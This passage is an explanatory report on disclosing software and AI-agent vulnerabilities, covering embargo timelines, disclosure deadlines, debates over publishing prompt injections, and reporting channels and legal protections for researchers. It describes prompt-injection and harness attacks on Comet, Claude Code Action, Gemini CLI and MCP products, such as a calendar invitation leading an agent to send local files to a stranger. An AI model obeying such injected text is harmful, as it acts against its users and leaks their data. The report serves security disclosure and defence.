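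PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, is the best documented of the four cases. Willison (2026) quotes both the finders' timeline and the PHP Foundation's account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | The security firm Wiz finds the first vulnerability with the help of AI models |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its findings to PHP's security team |
| 21 September | PHP acknowledges the reports and starts work on a fix |
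| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The CVE identifiers leak, with a wrong severity score but no technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 UTC | PHP announces the coming release early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif, another firm that had reported the issues, mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix a day ahead of schedule, with exploits already in circulation |

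The embargo lasted 57 days and failed at the very end because people made mistakes, not because an attacker rediscovered the vulnerabilities. Nearly half of that time had passed before PHP acknowledged the reports, and a faster reply in August might have helped users more than anything that happened in October.

### What has been measured

These cases show that embargoes can fail quickly, but not how often they do, because people rarely write about embargoes that hold. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to track many reports and record how many reached someone else before the fix was released.

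Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's programme for paying outsiders who find vulnerabilities now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This is an actual count from a large company, but interpreting it requires the total number of reports. If that total also rose fifteenfold, a report is no more likely to be a duplicate than before.

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* cites a VulnCheck count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. People are finding more vulnerabilities, but they may not be finding the same ones. If software contains as many undiscovered vulnerabilities as Rescorla feared, a great many people can search without often finding the same one. Anthropic reports that it is seeing more rediscovery, but its announcement gives no figure. Garrity noticed that several projects had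 apparently patched bugs before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people had found those bugs first.

The value of *r*, the number that matters most in the illustration, is still unknown. There is much less doubt that it has risen, since several independent sources report more duplicates and none reports fewer. It has probably risen a good deal since 2017, particularly for bugs that current models find easily.

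Vendors could measure how often different people report the same bug, because a company with a reward programme knows when each report arrived, which reports describe the same bug, and when it released the fix. If Google published the share of valid bugs that a second person reported within 30, 60 and 90 days, researchers could base deadlines on data instead of anecdotes.

### Shorter embargoes

The simplest response is to shorten the deadline, as Project Zero and Anthropic have done. This helps only if it makes vendors fix bugs faster. A vendor that needs 45 days and can't be hurried is worse off with a 30-day deadline than with a 60-day one, because everybody will know about the bug for 15 days before the vendor fixes it. With the 60-day deadline, at worst a few people who found the bug themselves would know about it during that time.

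The PHP case shows how much harm a 30-day deadline could do. Counting from Wiz's report, it would have expired on 23 September, two days after PHP acknowledged the report and four weeks before there was a fix. Anthropic's 14-day extension would have moved it to 7 October, still before the fix. PHP might have answered sooner if it had known it had only 30 days. If it hadn't answered sooner, attackers would have had the details for weeks before there was a patch.

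Vendors raised two further objections when Project Zero consulted them. They might have to fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more serious ones that came with no deadline, and vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. In response, Project Zero decided to shorten the deadline in stages. This gives vendors until 2028 to improve, but for more than a year the team will keep embargoes longer than its own argument suggests is safe.

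Volunteers mostly can't hire people to work faster, as large companies can. Craig-Wood's project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month, about three quarters of which contained something that needed attention. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, released its latest version two months later than usual, which Willison attributes mainly to the large number of AI-assisted reports. In ITPro, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

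Researchers can take on some of this work. Anthropic includes a proposed patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending many reports. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which checks AI-found vulnerabilities and removes duplicates, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A maintainer still has to read each proposed patch, because a bad one can introduce a new bug.

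Organisations that install patches slowly also lose time. If a vendor working under Full 30 releases a fix on day 20, the details come out ten days later. A company that installs updates once a month, on a day unrelated to the release, then has a two-in-three chance of still being vulnerable. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that monthly patching is now slower than disclosure.

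Researchers disagree about how much those ten days matter. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details private afterwards only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details. Anand's experiment supports Silvanovich, at least for skilled attackers and simple bugs, but waiting may stop people who would only copy a published exploit.

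### Releasing fixes at once

A vendor can also release each fix as soon as it is ready instead of holding it for a scheduled date. Anand wants vendors to treat every critical bug as an emergency, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy also calls for faster patching and release. Quick release is especially valuable in open-source projects, because attackers may be able to see a fix as soon as its author shares it.

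Shorter deadlines leave less time to test a fix and give less warning to the people who install it. Many companies like updates to arrive on a fixed day so that staff are available if something breaks. A hospital that gets an urgent patch on a Friday evening has to choose between installing it untested and leaving the hole open all weekend.

If a fix isn't ready, a vendor may be able to switch off the affected feature temporarily, and Silvanovich expects more vendors to try this. It should suit agents fairly well, since a harness can often do without one tool for a few days, but customers whose work depends on that tool will like it much less.

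### Small private groups

Another option is to keep the embargo but tell fewer people, who can then prepare their patches together. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), published by the software company Red Hat, defends such a process, which depends on people and trust, against pressure to work as fast as AI.

Each additional member makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 members has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that it gets out is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). A smaller group is less likely to leak, but it leaves more people out. Small projects and the organisations that patch slowest are unlikely to be invited, so they hear about the vulnerability at the same time as attackers.

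Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, ran into this problem. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic loosened its rules after financial regulators privately pressed for findings to be shared more widely. VulnCheck may also give its customers early access to vulnerability details, while the vendor is still working on a patch. Those customers can defend themselves sooner, but everyone else is at greater risk if one of them leaks the details.

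A private group also doesn't prevent independent rediscovery. It protects against leaks, as in the PHP case, but a stranger could still find the same flaw by asking a similar model to look at the code.

### Faster automatic updates

Automatic updates shorten the patch gap, which no disclosure deadline can do directly. For an agent that runs on its vendor's computers, the gap can be almost zero, because the vendor fixes the software once for every user. Outsiders may also never see the patch, in which case they can't turn it into an exploit. A harness that people install on their own machines has neither advantage.

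Automatic updates also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Organisations that run power stations or medical equipment have good reasons to test updates first, and some can't install them without stopping work. For software like this, Anthropic promises to agree on a timetable with the vendor.

An update to a tool server can itself be an attack, as it was with postmark-mcp. An agent's owner who installs every update immediately gets fixes sooner, but also makes it easy for whoever controls a tool server to attack the agent. Fogel's advice to ask the user again when a tool's description changes would reduce this risk, but it would delay some genuine fixes until a person read them.

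## Attacks that no patch removes

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor time to write a fix, but many prompt injections can't be fully fixed. The model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, so the vendor can only make the attack less likely to succeed. Researchers disagree about whether private reporting makes sense for such attacks.

### Blocking one prompt

In the penguin example, the vendor could block the exact sentence that the cook added to the soup recipe. The cook could then ask for a fact about flightless birds instead. The model would still follow instructions it found in recipes, and the vendor could not block every wording of a request because there are far too many.

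A filter that recognises many phrasings is harder to get past, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in about 460.

An attacker's failed attempts need not reach the victim. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how researchers at the AI security company refined an injection on accounts they controlled, after which a single attempt would be enough against a real target. They note that making so many attempts gives defenders a chance to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable. Attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

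The company Preamble says it privately told OpenAI about prompt injection on 3 May 2022. It published its report, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, on 22 September 2022, when the subject was already in the news. Prompt injection still works, so if Preamble had waited for a complete fix, the report would still be unpublished.

A process that ends with a fix can therefore go wrong in two ways. The vendor may block the researcher's example and close the report while the weakness remains, or it may do nothing. Willison writes in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors did not fix an alarming number of the problems that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to them. A deadline helps when the vendor does nothing, because the researcher can eventually publish, but it doesn't help when everyone believes the problem is gone.

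### Bargury's case for sharing prompts

Vendors ask researchers to report successful prompt injections privately, which implies that publishing them is irresponsible. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, accepts private reporting for vulnerabilities that a vendor can fix, but thinks it is the wrong practice for prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, published on his blog, mbgsec, in April 2025, he argues that when a vendor blocks one prompt, another will surface, often on the same day, and that calling the first one "fixed" only makes defenders less careful.

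Bargury calls prompt injection a design choice, a trade-off between power and risk. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it do anything it could do for its user. A successful injection therefore shows what the vendor's choice means for customers. He argues that companies can't make informed decisions about agents without vivid examples of what could go wrong, and that vendors won't hold back powerful features unless the public is watching.

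Bargury would treat injected prompts like malware. An operating system that can run any program can also run a malicious one, and researchers don't report each new virus privately to Microsoft or Apple. They share the virus, "or rather its hash", as soon as possible so that others can recognise it. He still sees a use for private reports, because a vendor may take a risk without realising it, but he wants them to address the agent's architecture instead of a particular prompt.

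The comparison with malware is weakest on what people would share. A hash of a prompt would match only exact copies, and attackers can easily reword a prompt, so defenders would need the prompt itself. Publishing it would give it to attackers too. Defenders also usually find malware because somebody is already using it, but a researcher's new prompt has not yet been used against anyone.

The comparison works better after a real attack. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent, that also installed a second agent. The unauthorised version was available for eight hours. Bargury's newsletter, mbgsec, carried an analysis of the root cause about 12 hours after Cline's advisory. The attackers already knew the method, so secrecy would have protected people only from imitators. Other projects could use the analysis to check whether they were exposed.

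### The case against sharing them

Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes about AI security, shares Bargury's premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quotes her argument at length to answer it. She argues that publishing a successful prompt can't make anyone safer because no patch exists, and that an attacker can copy the prompt and vary it automatically until a version works. She accuses security firms that keep public libraries of test prompts of endangering their own clients.

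Miessler also gives what he considers the best version of the argument. It holds that security researchers already agree that nobody should publish a zero-day exploit immediately. Injected prompts have no complete patch either, and attackers can move faster than defenders, so researchers should not publish those immediately either.

A vendor that learns of an attack before the public does may be able to limit the damage, perhaps by removing one of the agent's permissions, even if it can't fix the model. Until the vendor acts, an ordinary user may have no defence except to stop using the agent.

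Miessler replies that partial defences are worth having, and that cutting the risk by 50 to 90 per cent would be significant. He also thinks competent attackers can already automate their search for prompts. Both points are reasonable, but the percentages are his own rough figures. His evidence that sharing attacks helps defenders more than attackers comes from research by his own AI system, and he describes the results as mixed.

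Even at those percentages, much depends on how many people can use a defence. If only half the targets adopt it, then by the break-even formula for publication, a defence that stops 50 per cent of attacks offsets a 33 per cent increase in attacks, and one that stops 90 per cent offsets an 82 per cent increase.

Some users do have defences. Willison (2026) endorses Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. People who use an agent in a web browser have fewer options. BeyondMachines recommends setting a password manager to require confirmation before it fills in a password, which should help against one of the attacks Zenity found.

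None of these measures requires the exact wording of a successful prompt. Bargury's customers could make an informed choice after watching a video of the attack and reading which permissions made it possible. Cox mainly objects to publishing the wording. Miessler reports that he and his colleagues already share techniques and new classes of attack but keep private the prompts that worked on their customers. This seems the best compromise, although it protects less when the technique is very simple.

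### What Perplexity could fix

Bargury's company, Zenity, tested his principle on Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Zenity found that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on a user's computer and send them to a stranger. The user only had to ask the agent to accept the meeting. Bargury said in Zenity's announcement, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems."

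Zenity nevertheless reported the attack privately, on 22 October 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it after 43 days and issued a fix after 93, three days past Zenity's 90-day deadline. Four days later, Zenity reported a way round the fix and extended the deadline to 120 days. On day 114, it confirmed that a second fix worked, and it published afterwards.

Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a companion post, identifies three causes: Comet didn't separate the user's commands from untrusted text well enough, the agent had unrestricted access to local files, and it could read those files without the user's explicit approval. Perplexity removed the agent's access in the browser's code, so no prompt can make it open local files, although the user can still open them. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation, which Zenity calls a soft boundary, unlike the hard boundary in the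 code. Perplexity hasn't eliminated the first cause, and Zenity expects prompt injection to continue.

So the wait was worthwhile even though the attack began with an unfixable weakness, because Perplexity could remove the permission that made it so harmful. The report led to a change in the architecture, which is also consistent with what Bargury wrote in 2025.

Publishing the injected text after the fix, as Zenity did, is harder to justify. Attackers can no longer use the text to steal files through Comet, but Zenity says it found related vulnerabilities in browsers from several vendors. The part of the text that gets an agent to obey might work on some of those browsers, and a description would have been enough for most readers.

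### Repeated patches and a changed trust model

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on GitHub, for example to review changes that strangers propose to a project. Microsoft (2026) points out that the computer running the agent may hold cloud credentials and the tokens a project uses to publish its software. An attacker who steals those tokens could use them to attack everyone who installs the next release.

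Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Elad Meged found a vulnerability in Claude Code Action, then two more, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. The first got past 23 checks and let an attacker run any command. Anthropic then removed the agent's command-line access, but Meged extracted secrets through actions that the harness approved automatically because they only read data. He told Help Net Security that each patch showed him what Anthropic now considered safe, and so where to look next.

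Anthropic paid Meged for each round of findings. He thinks it was right to pay, and he doesn't call the fixes careless. He objects that rewarding each bypass treats it as an isolated bug and suggests the problem is solved, when the underlying exposure remains.

Other people found different ways to attack the same product. Tenable (2026), a security company, reported one in February. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes another, which Anthropic patched within four days. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a third, which Anthropic rated as high severity. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, a secondhand account, the researcher RyotaK reported about fifty ways around the agent's controls.

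Private reporting led Anthropic to close each of the holes that Meged and the others found. But a company deciding whether to use Claude Code Action would have wanted to know that researchers kept finding more, and a separate embargo on each one delays that information. After the second or third bypass, a researcher could publish a general warning against giving an agent both strangers' text and valuable credentials, while keeping the latest bypass private.

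Google's response to Meged was more general. He tested its coding agent, Gemini CLI, in a configuration that Google's documentation recommended for untrusted input. Google called its fix an "Update to the Trust Model", and Meged prefers that wording because it describes a structural problem. Google published the advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), in April with the maximum severity score of 10.0. It credits Meged and a researcher at another company, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

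The advisory describes two changes Google made to Gemini CLI, both narrower than the redesign of the agent's entire trust model that Witts reports. When no person was present, Gemini CLI used to trust the settings in whatever folder it was working on, and now someone has to mark the folder as trusted. In one mode, it also used to ignore the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, which it now enforces.

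The new rule about folders breaks some existing workflows, so Google told users to review theirs and decide whether the input was trustworthy. The fix could work properly only if users read about it. An administrator who marks every folder as trusted to get the workflows running again may bring back part of the old problem.

### Harness flaws that needed no prompt injection

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. The software accepted tool requests or approvals without checking that they were genuine, according to The Hacker News (2026). In several of the attacks, the model never ran, so even a model that could resist every injected prompt wouldn't have stopped them.

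These flaws suited coordinated disclosure much better than prompt injection does. Vercel released its fixes on 10 July and Google on 16 July, and AWS had fixed its service by the end of July. Google's and Vercel's customers had to update, while AWS's didn't have to do anything. Ingber and Ivgi sent their proofs of concept to the vendors and didn't publish them.

AWS fixed its service but not Strands, the open-source software on which, the researchers say, it built that service. If a conversation's history ends with a tool request, a Strands agent still runs that tool without consulting the model. This is dangerous only if an application lets untrusted people put such a request there. AWS told the researchers that customers were responsible for preventing this, and it responded with a documentation page warning developers about the behaviour. In April, somebody had proposed removing the shortcut,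 but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it.

### The dispute over MCP

A harness can start an MCP tool server on its own computer by running a command from its settings. Anyone who can change those settings can therefore make the computer run a command of their choice. In April 2026, OX Security reported that several products let outsiders do this.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes "a critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP and attributes it to a design decision by Anthropic, not a coding error. OX estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, though it counts only about 7,000 publicly accessible ones. It ran commands on six companies' live services. In a technical companion post, OX says it asked Anthropic either to have developers set a list of permitted commands in advance or to add a setting that clearly marks the use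 of arbitrary commands as dangerous.

According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the protocol because the behaviour was "expected". Anthropic considered the default secure and developers responsible for checking any input they passed to it. It didn't object when OX said it would publish.

The MCP project takes a similar view. Its *Security Policy* states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that this way of starting servers is not a sandbox. But the passage covers only attacks between a harness and a server, while OX's complaint is about a third party who gains control of the settings.

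Anthropic is right that the feature is meant to start programs. Developers who let strangers choose the program have made their own mistake, and OX obtained CVE identifiers for individual products, not for MCP. But when this many developers make the same mistake, a safer default would probably prevent a lot of harm. One of the products, Flowise, had restricted which commands people could use, and OX still found a way around the restriction. Fixing products one at a time may go much as it did with Claude Code Action.

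Anthropic had no plan to change the protocol, so OX had no reason to keep the protocol's behaviour private. But OX's list of ten products marks only three as patched. It marks six as reported, so OX publicly named those products and the general route of attack before there was a fix. OX had some reason not to wait for vendors, since the maintainers of LangFlow, another affected product, took 66 days to acknowledge its report. OX also gave advice that customers could follow without a patch, such as keeping the services off the public internet and running them in a sandbox.

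### Three kinds of problem

Before choosing a disclosure policy, a researcher can ask what would have to change for the attack to stop working.

| Kind of problem | What would have to change | Example | Suitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the harness | Code that fails to enforce the product's own rules | Vercel's harness ran tools that the model hadn't requested | Tell the vendor privately, set a deadline, and publish details after the fix |
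| Weakness in the model | The model's tendency to obey text that it reads | Comet followed instructions in an invitation | Publish the class of attack, its consequences and the defences early; give exact prompts only to vendors and people who build defences |
| Documented design choice | What the vendor intends the product to do | MCP runs whatever command the settings contain | Give the vendor short notice, then publish the behaviour and how to use the product safely |

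The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) makes part of the same distinction. Its list of threats treats failures to distinguish between input and instructions separately from failures in the design of trust boundaries and privileges.

When the weakness is in the model, there is no fix to set a disclosure deadline by. The researcher should still warn the vendor first if it can quickly remove a permission or add a confirmation, but she needn't wait for the model to become immune. If the problem is a design choice, warning the vendor gives it a chance to reconsider, and the researcher can stop waiting if it refuses. Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes such a case, in which three coding agents remembered a user's approval of a folder indefinitely. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all closed the report without changing this, so there was no fix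 to delay publication for.

One attack can involve all three kinds. Comet's model followed a stranger's instructions, its harness gave the agent access to local files, and Perplexity had chosen to sell a browser that acts for its user. Zenity could have reported the file access privately and, on the same day, published a general warning about agents in browsers. OX could likewise have published its account of MCP while withholding the names of the unpatched products.

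It can also be hard to tell which part failed. Willison first described one of Rehberger's attacks on Claude Code as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed the attacker's instructions. An automatic safety check had let the malicious program start, and when Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, the same check blocked the attempt.

A vendor can also avoid the work of a fix by calling a behaviour "expected", while a researcher can gain attention and perhaps a reward by calling it a "critical vulnerability". To limit the influence of these incentives, a behaviour should count as a documented design choice only if the vendor had described it and its risks before anyone reported the problem. By that standard, AWS's page on Strands protects developers who read it from now on, but those who built on Strands earlier had no such warning and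 needed to be told about the behaviour as they would be about any other vulnerability.

Vendors can also change their minds. Gemini CLI's automatic trust in folders was normal behaviour until Google gave it the highest possible severity score. A researcher who isn't sure what she has found should therefore start with a private report, because she can still publish later but can't undo a publication. Reporting first delays her by only a week if the vendor replies in that time that the behaviour is intended.

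## Where to report, and legal protection for those who do

A researcher who wants to privately report an attack that works only on one company's harness can usually find that company's reporting page. But if her malicious timetable server makes agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forward their users' email, she has three vendors to tell, each with its own form and its own rules about what she may say afterwards. She also has to worry about whether her tests were legal.

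### One finding, several forms

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Developers run some of them, coordinators such as CERT/CC run others, and some are public databases of AI incidents. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

The forms also vary in length. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform where companies pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, has seven fields. MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems has 53. A short form takes less time to fill in, but the vendor may have to write back for details that a longer one would have collected.

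To report the timetable attack to all three vendors and CERT/CC, the researcher must fill in 30 or 31 required fields: five for Anthropic, four for OpenAI, eight or nine for Google and 13 for CERT/CC. Many of them are for the same information. Optional fields bring the total to as many as 68. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

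A researcher who wants to report an attack first has to find out where to send it. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC or MITRE. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme.

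Only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for whether the reporter has published the problem or is about to. On any form, a reporter who plans to publish should put the date in the description, because a vendor that doesn't know about a talk on Friday may leave the report until Monday.

Anthropic's form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database all accept anonymous reports, but anonymity gives limited protection to a researcher who attacked an agent on the vendor's computers. A useful report will describe the attack closely enough for the vendor to find the account that carried it out. An anonymous reporter may also find it hard to answer questions or collect a reward.

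### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source website, so people could report a flaw to many organisations at once. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academic researchers and nine worked for AI developers, including two each from Anthropic and OpenAI. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but recipients wanted plenty of detail. Child safety experts warned that people might send illegal images as evidence.

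The website starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

For the timetable server, the answers are no, yes and no, so the website shows questions about possible attackers and omits those about past harm. If the answer to the third question is yes, the website directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report, because even possessing such material can be a crime.

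Everyone else must fill in six fields and can complete up to 30. Once a reporter has named the affected products, the website suggests organisations that should probably be told. It then produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other programs can read it. A vendor's software could, for example, pick out every report about one version of a model without anyone retyping them. The reporter can download the report and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list.

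Six answers may not give a vendor enough information to reproduce an attack that works only one time in twenty, so a researcher reporting such an attack should fill in the longer form.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and they complained that some terms were unclear and that it had no "unknown" option. The consultation improved the form, but it couldn't show whether more people will report flaws or whether vendors will fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates to future research, and they note that most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

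### How far delivery has got

The FLARE-AI paper describes automatic delivery of reports to a choice of dozens of recipients. When the website opened on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demonstration and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations, which had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download.

FLARE-AI's best-documented connection is with CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, it connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosures. CERT/CC staff will review the reports and can issue CVE identifiers. Where warranted, they will also contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. That outreach could help our researcher a good deal, because CERT/CC may know of vulnerable products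 she has never heard of.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) also described the route to CERT/CC, and said the project was at an early stage and depended on AI companies choosing to take part. None of these accounts names an AI developer that already receives reports through FLARE-AI. A researcher who uses the website should ask each vendor to confirm that the report arrived, and send it directly to any vendor that doesn't.

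### Jailbreaks and the clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write mainly about jailbreaks of models rather than attacks on agents. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, where they have them. These programmes focus on problems such as data theft and access to other people's accounts.

Whether a finding is in scope can therefore depend on what the researcher makes the agent do. A prompt that makes an agent forward someone's email probably qualifies, while a similar prompt that makes it explain how to build a weapon may not. A researcher whose attack can do both is more likely to have her report considered if she presents the email forwarding first.

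OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Unlike an embargo, these agreements may have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. A researcher whose finding affects three vendors should read the terms before she submits it to any of them, because she may lose the right to tell the other two.

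Some programmes are less strict. Anthropic's ordinary vulnerability form allows public disclosure, and its newer channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement. That channel pays no reward, but anyone can use it, tell other affected vendors, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Outside such programmes, a report may get no reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is possible, but ignoring a report seems a poor defence when the sender still has a copy of the email, and an overworked safety team would explain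 the lack of replies just as well.

Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks: fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak needs a way to explain it in more detail than a thumbs-down button allows.

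Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports year-round and grade them on a common scale. It would tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the companies provide, and release statistics on how quickly each company fixes its models. The proposed clearinghouse is separate from Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds.

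| | FLARE-AI | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| What people can report | Any flaw or incident in an AI system | Jailbreaks and similar weaknesses in models |
| Reporter's identity | May stay anonymous | Checked by the clearinghouse |
| Who judges severity | Each recipient | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists |
| Who chooses the recipients | The reporter | The clearinghouse |
| Reward | None | Paid from a fund provided by AI companies |
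| Status in August 2026 | Early version in use | Proposal |

The clearinghouse would take more of the work off the researcher, but it would need money, specialist staff and the cooperation of rival companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside body to grade failures because companies have an incentive to understate the severity of their own. But if those companies paid for that body, they might expect some say in its grades.

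A common scale may be easier to arrange. Anthropic has already developed one for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and published it.

### Who would hold the reports

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its server by default, so someone who broke into it should find no archive to steal. An intruder who altered the website could presumably still copy new reports as people submitted them.

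Once the researcher sends her report, each recipient decides who on its staff can read it, so each added recipient increases the risk of a leak. She should check the list before sending, because the website selects likely recipients in advance, and these can include incident databases, some of which exist to make problems public. If she left a database selected and it published her report on the day the vendors received it, she would have disclosed a zero-day.

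The clearinghouse would have to keep the reports to grade them and coordinate fixes. It might also store jailbreak collections for companies to train their filters on. A leak could give attackers working methods against every participating company's models, already sorted by severity. It could also expose the names of the people who found those methods, since the clearinghouse would verify their identities.

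Most jailbreaks can't be fully patched, so any that leaked from the clearinghouse might stay useful to attackers for a long time. Once companies confirm that they have what they need, the clearinghouse could reduce this danger by deleting the exact prompts and keeping only the statistics.

Longpre and colleagues also warn that people could abuse automatic delivery. A prankster could easily send a dozen companies an invented vulnerability, and each would have to check it. Maintainers already receive more AI-written reports than they can handle. If reports went to CERT/CC first, its staff could check each one once for everyone, but this would add a delay, and CERT/CC would need enough staff to do it.

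### What the law allows researchers to test

Many countries make it a crime to access a computer without permission. The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which also lets some victims sue. A researcher who runs an open-source harness on her own laptop, with her own tool server and mailbox, faces little risk under these laws. If she attacks an agent on a company's computers, she may need the company's permission.

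Agents make permission harder to work out because they act on other people's systems. Suppose a travel company lets a researcher test its booking agent, and her injected instruction makes the agent change a reservation in an airline's database. The travel company could authorize testing of its own agent, but not of the airline's database. She can reduce this risk by connecting the agent only to test accounts or, better still, to copies of the outside services that she runs herself.

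Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful output from a model violates developers' usage policies. The developer can close the researcher's account, which could end her project, and in principle could sue her for breach of contract. A criminal charge is less likely. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by using their existing access for a forbidden purpose. But the Court left open whether a contract can set the limits of that access.

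Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, bans people from bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Decrypting a commercial harness to look for bugs could violate it even if the researcher never shares a copy. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one exemption covers good-faith security research. In 2024 the office recommended against another for research into problems such as bias in generative AI, because it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban on bypassing locks.

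In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who finds a vulnerability and demands money to keep quiet about it doesn't qualify.

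The policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't change the law. State prosecutors, foreign governments and companies that want to sue can ignore it, and a future attorney general could withdraw it without Congress. It was still in use in early 2026, judging by CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, had pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI but hadn't received the guidance it wanted. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

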